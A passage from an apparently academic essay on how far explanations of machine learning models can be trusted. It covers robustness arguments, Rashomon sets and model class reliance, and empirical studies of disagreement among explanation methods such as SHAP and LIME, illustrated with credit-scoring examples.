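The last column falls because, if ten methods each have a one-in-eight chance of going wrong independently, at least one will usually disagree with the rest. The shared fault makes them all agree every time, so perfect agreement among many imperfect methods starts to suggest the fault. If someone could rule the fault out, just three agreeing methods would make the claim 99.7% likely. In this example, looking for the shared fault is far more useful than adding methods.

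Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, as there usually are with explanations. Suppose that each method picks one of ten inputs as the most important, and that its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. Independent methods would rarely pick the same wrong input, so if three picked the same one, it would be right with a probability of about 99.9%. But if the shared fault would lead all three to the same wrong input, the probability is still only 73%.

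### Models trained on the same data

The main objection to Hancox-Li's argument is that equally accurate models have usually learned from the same data, so they share any fault in it. If a bank's records include only people who got loans, every model trained on those records will miss the people the bank refused. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it is hard to say what makes methods independent, and he leaves open in what sense equally accurate models could be independent.

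Orzack and Sober (1993) had raised a more general version of this objection in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. They argued that a robust result may reflect something the models have in common rather than anything about the world. If scientists know that one of the models is true, then anything all the models imply must be true, but scientists rarely know this. If the models are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, it isn't clear why their agreement should count as evidence. They also argued that only data can support a result. If scientists would still believe a robust result had the data turned out differently, they haven't tested it against the data.

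Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that a false model can have true parts. For example, a model in which goods melt in transit is false, but it correctly assumes that transport costs money. When economists vary the false parts and get the same result, they learn that the result doesn't depend on those parts, and they can be more confident that it follows from the assumptions the models share. The agreement increases their confidence in the result itself only if the shared assumptions are more credible than the ones they varied. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness is worthless if nothing supports the shared assumptions. They also cite Wimsatt's warning about models of evolution, many of which agreed that selection between groups has no effect. He argued that they agreed only because they shared a hidden assumption.

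Kuorikoski and colleagues ask only for a weak form of independence, in which modellers have no positive reason to believe that if one simplification causes a certain error, another causes it too. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argued that models are rarely independent in the way required, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni later replied. The philosopher Margherita Harris objects that the models share a core, so deriving a result with one set of simplifications makes it more likely that another set will yield it too. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, accepts some of the criticism and defends a more modest claim. He holds that agreement between theoretical models makes a result somewhat more credible, without necessarily making it probable, and isn't empirical evidence on its own. Agreement between experiments is different because experimental results are themselves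 evidence.

Explanations of machine learning models fall somewhere between the two. Hancox-Li replies to Orzack and Sober that their worry is less serious for such explanations, because the models are built on empirical data. This is a good answer to the complaint that agreement only reveals what follows from theoretical assumptions, because if borrowers had behaved differently, the trained models would have been different too. But it does not answer the complaint about what the models have in common, because they share the same data, and training a hundred models on one set of records does not produce a hundred independent observations of borrowers.

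Kuorikoski and colleagues' point about shared and varied assumptions suggests a better answer. A bank that tries different random seeds, model types and explanation methods varies its own choices but keeps the data fixed. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't depend on those choices. The agreement is then good evidence of a pattern in the records, but it is evidence of a pattern among borrowers only to the extent that the records can be trusted. No amount of such agreement would have helped with the pneumonia records, which made asthma look protective.

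The philosopher Schupbach proposed replacing independence with a more practical requirement, that each new method should be able to rule out some rival explanation of the agreement so far. Retraining a model can rule out luck in training, a second explanation method can rule out a quirk of the first, and records from another hospital can rule out the effect of local practice. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) discusses the limits of this account when applied to models. Lehtinen objects to the account's formal version, which assumes that the new method is almost certain to give the same result if the hypothesis is true. He thinks this is plausible only when the new method differs trivially from the old ones. The practical advice still seems sound, because it directs people to the source of error they have not yet checked.

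### Agreeing on the same case and differing on different ones

Schuster and Boge offer two criteria for applying these ideas to explanations. *Explanatory robustness* concerns whether different methods agree, and *explanation method robustness* concerns whether a single method is consistent. Each criterion has two conditions. In simplified notation, let z be a case, meaning an input and the model's output for it, and let A(z) and B(z) be two methods' explanations of that case. D is a distance between cases, d is a distance between explanations, and the Greek letters are thresholds that people set to suit the context.

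- Different methods agree on the same case: d(A(z), B(z)) < ε.
- Different methods disagree when one explains a case very unlike the other's: if D(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(A(z₁), B(z₂)) > ε′.
- One method gives similar explanations for similar cases: if D(z₁, z₂) < α, then d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) < δ.
- One method gives different explanations for very different cases: if D(z₁, z₂) > β, then d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) > δ′.

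Comparing two methods may first require putting their results into the same form, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The methods must also have the same goal. A list of what mattered in the model's prediction for Alice and a ranking of what matters across all its predictions can differ without either being wrong, and so can interventional and observational Shapley values.

The methods' results should differ between very different cases, because results that stay the same suggest that the methods aren't responding to the cases at all. If two thermometers both read 20 degrees in a living room, that is some evidence of the temperature. If they also both read 20 degrees in a freezer, they are probably stuck, and their agreement in the living room is no longer much evidence of the temperature there. Schuster and Boge mention an example from Cynthia Rudin in which nearly identical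 saliency maps are offered as explanations of two radically different predictions. Maps that look the same for trained and untrained networks fail a similar condition, which compares whole models instead of cases. A fault that makes several methods give the same result for everything is a shared fault of the kind in the probability example, and people can detect it fairly easily by trying very different cases.

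The demand that very different cases have different explanations is too strict. Two applicants who differ in almost every respect may both be refused because they missed payments. Schuster and Boge therefore allow a weaker version, in which very different cases may have similar explanations as long as this is unlikely.

They want each method to pass its own test before it is compared with others, because methods can agree on a single case by chance. If a method's list for Alice changes completely when her income changes by a few pounds, a match with another method's list is weak evidence. A case includes the model's output as well as the input because a tiny change to the input can flip the model's decision, and an explanation that stayed the same would hide something important.

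Schuster and Boge regard the criteria as necessary for trust but concede that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. They take failures to meet the criteria, found in the studies they cite, as grounds for distrust. They leave open how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness, which experiments with a known correct explanation could test. Meeting the criteria might not be enough, because several explanation methods could meet all four and describe the pneumonia model correctly, and a doctor could still conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

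When two methods disagree, one of them may still be right, so failing the criteria doesn't show that a particular explanation is wrong, either. But people can't tell from the comparison alone which to believe. People can also apply the criteria to whole models, in which case similar models should get similar explanations. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing the models' outputs will usually be enough to tell how similar they are, though they allow for measures that also consider the models' internal design. But two models can produce nearly the same outputs while relying on different inputs. If people compare only the outputs, a method that correctly reports this difference will fail the criteria.

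## Ties between equally accurate models

When equally accurate models rely on different inputs, even a perfect explanation method will give a different explanation for each. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this multiplicity of good models "Rashomon", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. He used the idea to criticise statisticians who assume a model of how their data arose, fit it and draw conclusions from it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, summarises his argument as saying that if many different models are equally good, these statisticians can't determine which one generated the data.

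### The Rashomon set and model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all linear models with certain inputs, and let e(f) be the average error of model f on new cases from the same population. Someone chooses a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

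R(ε) = { f in F : e(f) ≤ e(f_ref) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is at most ε above a reference model's. Because nobody knows which model in the class is best, Fisher and colleagues suggest using a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe injuries are. If that model belongs to the class, its error can't be lower than the best model's, so the set around it contains every model that the set around the best model would contain, and possibly more.

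*Model reliance* measures how much a model relies on an input. It is the model's error after the input's values are shuffled among the cases, divided by its error before. Shuffling removes any information the input carried about the outcome. A value of 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and a value of 2 means it doubles the error. Subtracting the two errors instead of dividing them works in much the same way.

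*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among models in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the input, and developers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on it. Fisher and colleagues also hope to use the range to learn how important the input is in the process that generated the data. The range includes this true value if at least one good model gives the input the same importance as the process does. That can happen even if no model in the class matches the process, but it isn't guaranteed.

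### An example with two inputs

Suppose a bank predicts a repayment score y from an applicant's income x₁ and spending x₂. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.95. The score is really the average of the two, plus noise with a variance of 1. The bank considers the models

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

where w is the weight on income. Such a model's prediction differs from the true average by (w − ½)(x₁ − x₂), and x₁ − x₂ has a variance of only 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1. The mean squared error is therefore

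e(w) = 1 + 0.1(w − ½)²

The best model has w = ½ and an error of 1, which is all noise. A model that uses only income (w = 1) or only spending (w = 0) has an error of 1.025, just 2.5% more.

Scrambling income removes the covariance between w·x₁ and the rest of the prediction error, y − (1 − w)x₂. This raises the squared error by twice that covariance, which is 2w × [0.975 − 0.95(1 − w)] = 1.9w² + 0.05w. Swapping w and 1 − w gives the reliance on spending.

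| Weight on income, w | Error | Added error when income is scrambled | Added error when spending is scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.006 | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.006 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.025 | 1.95 | 0 |

With the best model as the reference and a tolerance of 0.025, the Rashomon set contains every model from w = 0 to w = 1. Across these models, the reliance on income ranges from 0 to 1.95, or from 1 to 2.9 when expressed as a ratio. An applicant would learn from an explanation of one model that only her income matters, and from an explanation of another that only her spending does. Each explanation would be correct about its own model, but in this invented world the two inputs matter equally.

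Dropping an input and retraining measures how well the bank could do without that input, not how much a given model relies on it. A model retrained without income would perform no more than 2.5% worse, although the best model's reliance on income is 0.50. The bank could not drop both inputs, even though each range starts at 0, because the two reliances in the table always add up to at least 1. A good model that relies little on one input therefore relies heavily on the other.

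Scrambled records describe applicants who hardly exist, with high incomes and very low spending, much like the shuffled records of pregnant men. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of reliance, which counts only the information in one input that the others don't already provide. If the bank scrambled income only among applicants with the same spending, the error would rise by 0.0975w, so the range would shrink from 0–1.95 to about 0–0.1. The models are equally accurate because their predictions differ only slightly for real applicants, and differ strongly only for combinations of income and spending that almost never occur.

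### Where the ties come from

The models in the example tie because income and spending have a correlation of 0.95, so either input can largely replace the other. If the two were uncorrelated, x₁ − x₂ would have a variance of 2, and the models that use only one input would have an error 50% above the best. A tolerance of 0.025 would then admit only weights between 0.39 and 0.61, and the reliance on income would span the same range.

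Even with the correlation, the model with w = ½ has the lowest error, but the bank can only estimate errors from a finite number of applicants. The difference in squared error between this model and the income-only model averages 0.025 per applicant, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. In a test on 100 applicants, the income-only model would appear more accurate about one time in five. The bank would need about 650 applicants to pick the better model 98% of the time. No amount of data would separate the income-only model from the spending-only model by accuracy, because their errors are exactly equal.

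Noise has a similar effect. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, the one-input models would be only 0.6% worse than the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Semenova and colleagues showing that noisier data tend to produce larger Rashomon sets.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and describes the causes more generally. Data lose information about the world in two steps. First, a simplified account of how the data arise treats uncontrolled factors as random. Then a finite sample reveals only part of the remaining pattern. Better data can reduce only the second loss.

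Ganesh and colleagues put more weight on how developers use the freedom this leaves them. Developers make some choices deliberately, such as using a simple model because it is easy to understand. They make others by convention, such as copying popular settings without checking whether they suit the task, and some arbitrarily, such as picking a random seed. Most real choices are a mix of these. When several models are equally accurate, such choices determine which explanation a loan applicant gets, even if, like the random seed, they have nothing to do with borrowers.

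### Tolerance and model class

The size of a Rashomon set depends heavily on the tolerance. In the example, a model qualifies if its weight on income is within √(10ε) of ½:

| Tolerance above the best error | Weights on income | Reliance on income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.07 to 1.31 |
| 2.5% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.95 |
| 10% | −0.5 to 1.5 | about 0 to 4.35 |

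At 10%, the set includes models with a negative weight on income. In explanations based on these models, an applicant's above-average income lowers her score, while in explanations based on other models in the set, it raises her score.

The right tolerance depends on its purpose. Hancox-Li describes tied models as ones whose accuracies are so close that the differences may be due to chance, which suggests basing the tolerance on sampling error. A bank with more data would then use a smaller tolerance. But a bank might also accept a model that is easier to explain even if it is clearly a little less accurate. Including every model the bank would accept then requires a larger tolerance.

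The range for income also depends on the reference model. If the bank already uses the model based only on income and takes it as the reference, a tolerance of 0.025 allows errors of up to 1.05, and the top of the range rises from 1.95 to 2.83.

Fisher and colleagues point out that a more flexible class also makes the set larger. Suppose the bank adds a third input, the average of income and spending. A model that uses only this average has an error of 1, as low as any. Scrambling income or spending doesn't affect this model, so the lowest reliance on each is now 0, even with no tolerance. If the bank instead considered only models with equal weights, a single model would remain and there would be no tie. So a finding that all good models rely on an input may partly reflect which models the researcher chose to consider.

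Ganesh and colleagues think most definitions are too narrow because they fix the dataset or the type of model and compare only prediction error. They would also count models that result from different ways of collecting and processing data, which enlarges the set. Their definition lets people require similarity on several measures, each with its own threshold, and adding a measure can only shrink the set.

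### Race and criminal history

In the example, every model that relies less on income relies more on spending. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) developed a way to show such trade-offs in real data. A variable importance cloud records the importance of every input for every good model. In the example, it would be a curve from the point where only spending matters to the point where only income does. Dong and Rudin applied the method to criminal justice, marketing and image classification, and found that an input's importance can change dramatically between models of about the same accuracy.

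The study's criminal justice data came from records connected with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Hancox-Li took his example of the trade-off between race and criminal history from this study. If a model that relies heavily on race and one that hardly uses it are equally accurate on these records, neither can show whether race is important, because their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

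A Rashomon set can still support a definite conclusion. Fisher and colleagues used public criminal records from Broward County to study how much COMPAS itself relies on race and sex. The company doesn't publish its model, so they took a broad class of flexible models that predict the COMPAS score and calculated how much the good ones could rely on these inputs. They concluded that race, sex and inputs that may stand in for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does. The result doesn't conflict with Dong and Rudin's finding, which concerns models of reoffending rather than of COMPAS scores.

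### Contradictory explanations for the same person

Model reliance describes a model's accuracy over a whole population, but an applicant wants to know about her own case. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how often equally good models give the same person different Shapley values. They used three public datasets, in which the bad outcomes were missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and insurance claims.

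For each dataset they trained 1,224 models, covering logistic regression and two kinds of neural network in 408 configurations with three random seeds each. They kept the 36 models (the top 3%) that best separated people with bad outcomes from the rest. They also trained the best configuration 100 times on the same data, changing only the seed. Then they calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model in both groups, reusing the same random samples so that identical models would produce identical explanations.

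Brunet and colleagues then compared models in pairs and looked at the five inputs with the largest Shapley values for each person. They counted a disagreement if the two top-five lists contained different inputs or gave an input a different sign. They counted a contradiction if at least one input in either list raised the predicted risk under one model and lowered it under the other. The table shows the averages when they drew the absent inputs from the data:

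| | Credit card | Loan delinquency | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 36 models: disagreement | 90.3% | 69.8% | 89.2% |
| Best 36 models: contradiction | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| 100 retrained models: disagreement | 67.2% | 47.1% | 60.9% |
| 100 retrained models: contradiction | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |

Comparing each person with the average applicant instead raised the contradiction rate for the best credit card models to 62.7%. Even lists of three inputs disagreed more than 35% of the time in every setting.

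The disagreement figures partly reflect strict counting, because two lists disagree even if they differ only in fifth place. A contradiction is more serious, but it can consist of a large positive value under one model and a tiny negative one under the other. Brunet and colleagues also trained the best 36 models on different random portions of the data, so the models differed in more than type and settings. The 100 retrained models are a cleaner test of chance in training. They contradicted each other much less often, but the rate was still about 10% in the two credit datasets, which is high for an arbitrary change.

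The models agreed much more about whom to accept. With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models disagreed on between 4.35% and 12.7% of people. But a bank can't use this agreement to tell which applicants' explanations are reliable. In the credit card and insurance data, the variation in the models' predictions for a person had almost no correlation with how much the models' explanations agreed. In the loan data, explanations agreed less where predictions varied more, but the correlation was only weak to moderate.

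Brunet and colleagues also worked out when explanations of linear models can contradict each other. An input's Shapley value for a given person can change sign from one linear model to another only if the input's coefficient does. They proved that the range of coefficients among good models widens as two inputs, such as income and spending, become more strongly correlated. They had no such proof for neural networks.

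In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) fixed everything random in training except the networks' initial parameters. They trained 100 small networks on each of three datasets of numerical measurements and 20 on news articles, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The remaining networks assigned almost identical probabilities to the possible answers. Their explanations were very diverse in most cases, even though the researchers compared each pair of networks only on inputs where both gave the same answer.

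### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments test which kinds of models and which sources of chance matter most. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used 2,131 real driving scenes and two classes of models that identify which object, such as a pedestrian, caused the car's action. The boosted decision trees processed pairs of objects, while the graph neural networks processed the whole scene. All 100 tree models performed within about 2% of each other, and 32 of the 116 networks reached at least 95% of the best network's performance.

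For each scene, the researchers ranked more than 40 features by importance in each model. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models produce the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks, while 32 random rankings would score about 0.03. With only correct predictions included, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14. The models agreed more on which few features mattered most than on the full ranking, so a short list of top features would hide some of the disagreement.

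Spieker and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem, for instance because a scene can contain several good reasons to stop. The model class also seems to contribute a good deal, since the gap between trees and networks is large. But the two classes received the scenes in different forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model class.

Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness in training: the initial parameters, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying one source at a time or all three together. They then used four attribution methods to measure how many of the most important inputs two networks shared when both gave the same answer.

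In the three datasets that weren't photographs, changing the initial parameters generally produced the least overlap between explanations. It also left the fewest networks within a given tolerance of the best, because their accuracies varied more. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations will differ. In the two sets of photographs, the source of randomness mattered less. The reason is unclear, because the networks used for the photographs were also of a different type.

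The overlap for photographs also hardly changed as the tolerance rose from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, whereas the tolerance makes an enormous difference in the two-input example. The two examples use different measures. Model class reliance is a range between extremes, which a larger tolerance can only widen. Apicella and colleagues measured the average overlap between pairs of networks, which can stay the same if the added networks resemble the ones already there. Their pools also contained only networks produced by ordinary training, and a full Rashomon set may include much stranger ones. A developer who wants to know what would probably have happened with another training run needs the average, but showing that every good model relies on an input requires the range.

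None of these studies shows how common ties are in general. Müller and colleagues and Spieker and colleagues allowed a gap of about 5% from the best model, Brunet and colleagues took the top 3% of their models regardless of the gap, and Apicella and colleagues tried ten tolerances. The percentages therefore aren't comparable across studies.

### Are many good models an advantage?

Rudin co-wrote the papers on model class reliance and variable importance clouds, yet she regards having many equally accurate models as an advantage. As Hancox-Li presents her view, it lets an expert add requirements to a model without making it less accurate. Experts might insist, for example, that an applicant's predicted risk never falls as the applicant's debt rises. With hundreds of accurate models to choose from, one may already meet this requirement, whereas imposing it would probably reduce accuracy if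 there were only one.

The same reasoning applies to simplicity. Breiman believed that simplicity and accuracy conflict. Apicella and colleagues report that Semenova and colleagues have shown that when a problem has many near-optimal models, some of them can be simple. Rudin now argues that people can achieve causality, simplicity and accuracy without the limitations that worried Breiman.

Hancox-Li agrees that this is an advantage if an expert is available and people can trust her to base her requirements on reality. But he doubts that this will usually settle which explanation is right, because when many inputs affect one another, experts are unlikely to know enough to say which of several models, each ranking the inputs differently, is closest to the truth. In the two-input example, a loan officer might know that neither higher income nor higher spending lowers the score. That rules out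 the negative weights but leaves every model from w = 0 to w = 1. Someone at the bank still has to choose among them, and may be tempted to pick the one that looks best to customers or regulators.

The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A bank can make its decisions with any model that satisfies its experts, even if fifty others would have satisfied them too. But if it wants to tell applicants why people default, it has a problem as long as those models give different reasons.

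Expert knowledge can help with this second task without singling out one model. If the loan officer also knew that income matters at least as much as spending, only weights of ½ or more would remain. Reliance on income would then range from 0.50 to 1.95, and the bank could say that every acceptable model depends on income. But she would have to know this from a source other than the bank's records. If she had learned it from an earlier model trained on the same records, her requirement would only repeat the choice someone made in picking that model.

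## Ties between explanations of a single model

Even after a bank has chosen one model, several explanations of the same prediction can be equally good. The explanation depends on the method and settings the bank chooses and, for many methods, on random samples. Also, a refused applicant could usually have qualified in more than one way.

### Different methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree about the same prediction and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

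The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs near the case being explained and reports its coefficients, whereas SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs.

Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Four of them compare the top *k* inputs of two explanations:

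- feature agreement: the share of the top *k* that appears in both lists
- rank agreement: the share that appears in both lists at the same position
- sign agreement: the share that appears in both lists with the same sign
- signed rank agreement: the share that matches in both position and sign

Suppose one list has income, debt and age, in that order, and another has debt, income and savings, all with positive signs. Feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3, but rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 0. The other two measures, which apply to any chosen set of inputs, are the ordinary rank correlation and the share of pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order.

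The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with seven inputs and 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. For a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the 11 most important words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

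Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Two random lists of five inputs out of seven share 3.6 inputs on average, so a feature agreement of 0.71 on the COMPAS data would be no better than chance. Random sampling within the explanation methods can't explain much of the disagreement. For the COMPAS data, KernelSHAP used all 128 combinations of inputs, so its Shapley values were exact. The researchers ran the other sampling methods until more samples made little difference.

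A pattern among the gradient methods suggests a better explanation. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Two explanations can tie even when the model is linear. Suppose a bank calculates risk as 3 × (missed payments) + 1 × (debt in thousands of pounds). Alice has missed one payment and owes £5,000, while the average applicant has missed two and owes £4,000.

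| Method | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley value, absent inputs drawn independently | −3 | 1 |

All six numbers are exact. The gradient is the effect of one more missed payment or another £1,000 of debt. Gradient times input compares Alice with someone with no missed payments or debt, so her debt ranks first. The Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, who has missed more payments, so her payment record lowers her risk. SmoothGrad would give the same numbers as the gradient, because the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would match gradient times input.

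These methods answer different questions, so they are alternatives only if nobody has specified which question the explanation should answer. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions. The participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of their answers. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they favoured KernelSHAP. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Some participants also said LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

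Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Choosing an explanation by intuition can bring in useful background knowledge, but it also makes surprising results easier to dismiss. One participant noticed that gradient times input highlighted only age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. Someone who trusted only explanations that looked sensible might have discarded that explanation.

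### Repeated runs of one method

Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. The two lists Alice received at the start came from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, which measured how often this happens. SHAP takes its values for absent inputs from a set of past records, called the background. People often use a random sample of about 100 records as the background, so another run can give a different explanation.

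The study used two random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. One was for training the model and the other was for choosing the background records. The study held one seed fixed and changed the other to compare their effects. It used five types of model and ran each setting five times, which gave ten pairs of runs for each person.

The table gives results for FT-Transformer, a neural network, when only the background seed changed. Its top-three lists changed more often than those of the other four model types.

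| Dataset | People | Inputs | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

In the first two datasets, most changes were lower on the list. In Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious loan delinquency, even the top input often changed. In a further test on medical data with 278 inputs, the top three differed in 78–84% of comparisons.

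Changing the training seed generally mattered more in the two small datasets, and changing the background seed mattered more in the two large ones. The researchers considered this consistent with small datasets producing more varied models. But SHAP also samples combinations of inputs when there are too many to try, and the background seed didn't control that sampling, so the background records may not account for all of the variation between runs.

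Alice is an extreme case. No two of her five runs gave the same top-three list, and none of her inputs reached the top three in more than three runs. Her existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three inputs reached the top three in at least four runs. The model gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. With some models of the Give Me Some Credit data, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones.

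### Small changes in size, large changes in rank

The same runs looked almost perfectly stable by another measure, the Euclidean distance between two lists of Shapley values (the square root of the summed squared differences). To judge whether a distance was large, the researchers compared it with distances from random simulations. One simulation divided a fixed total among the inputs at random, and another started from a shared ranking and randomly changed it. Each simulation's threshold was its lowest average distance over a range of settings.

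When pairs of runs were compared by the size of their values, the share above the threshold rounded to 0% in all four datasets. Two runs can have different top-three lists and still be close by this measure when several inputs have similar values. Suppose one run gives six inputs the values 0.050, 0.048, 0.046, 0.044, 0.042 and 0.040, and the next run gives them the same values in reverse order. The two top-three lists share no inputs, but the distance between the runs is only 0.017. For a dataset with ten inputs, the study's formula puts the threshold at about 0.125, so this pair would count as very stable.

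The contrast between 0% and 49% partly depends on the thresholds, though. The threshold for top-three lists was so low that replacing a single input exceeded it, so the percentages in the table are the shares of pairs whose lists changed at all. The researchers had also set the amount of disturbance in the simulated rankings to match what they observed, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether the lists changed more than they should have. Still, an applicant who receives three reasons and no numbers would notice a replaced reason, however small the change in the values behind it.

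When inputs have nearly equal importance values, their ranks can change between runs without either run being badly wrong. If six inputs matter about equally, it is a mistake to report only three of them as the main reasons.

### When a new background changes the question

Choosing background records at random adds noise to the estimate of a Shapley value, but choosing a different kind of background changes the value being estimated. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income, and Alice earns £28,000. If the inputs are drawn independently, the Shapley value of her income is her income minus the background's average income, in thousands of pounds.

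| Background | Average income | Contribution of Alice's income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £30,000 | −2 |
| Approved applicants | £36,000 | −8 |
| Refused applicants | £25,000 | +3 |

If incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000, the average of a random sample of 100 applicants is typically off by about £1,000. The −2 for Alice's income then varies by about a point from run to run. With 10,000 records, the error shrinks to about a tenth of a point. But more records of refused applicants would bring the estimate closer to +3, not to −2. Both figures are correct, because her income lowers her score relative to applicants in general and raises it relative to those the bank refused.

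Some technical settings change the target in the same way. K-Means, a common option in SHAP, groups similar records and uses the centre of each group as the background. If a group's members owe £4,000, £8,000 and £15,000, their average debt is £9,000, which the software rounds to the nearest recorded value, £8,000. A model that flags debts above £10,000 would flag one of the three people but not the centre, so replacing the group with its centre changes the average output, even though the centre summarises the group reasonably well.

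*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that using K-Means group centres as the background made repeated runs much more alike, but often moved the SHAP values away from those obtained with all the training records. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from that reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random samples. A bank that checked only whether its explanations were repeatable would have preferred K-Means. Whether that choice would have been wrong depends on what the bank wanted to estimate, because the K-Means values may be accurate for their own background. But an applicant seems to have little reason to want a comparison with group centres.

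### Unstable explanations of unstable models

Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, carried out an early and influential test of this. For an input x and its explanation f(x), they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A large value means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the explanation. The tests covered seven methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, and used tables of data, handwritten digits and photographs. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier but not of a neural network. In one photograph, a change that people could hardly see lowered the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

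Methods that query the model around an input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods. Random sampling may explain part of this. If two runs on the same input can give different explanations, then dividing the difference between the explanations of two nearby inputs by the tiny distance between those inputs can produce a large ratio even when the change of input had no effect.

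Hancox-Li uses these results as evidence that such explanations may not reflect real patterns. He argues that people expect similar things in the world to have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems. They also expect a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, particularly if the outputs are the same.

The second expectation can fail. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends an input of 2.99 down one branch and an input of 3.01 down another. The two branches may use entirely different inputs, so a correct explanation should change abruptly. An explanation can even be right to change when the output barely does. Take the model

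f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x)

where the sine is in radians. The second term never adds more than 0.001, so the output is almost exactly x. But the slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.00314. A gradient explanation would report that the input matters a great deal in one place and not at all a hair's breadth away. It would be correct both times, because the model itself has tiny ripples.

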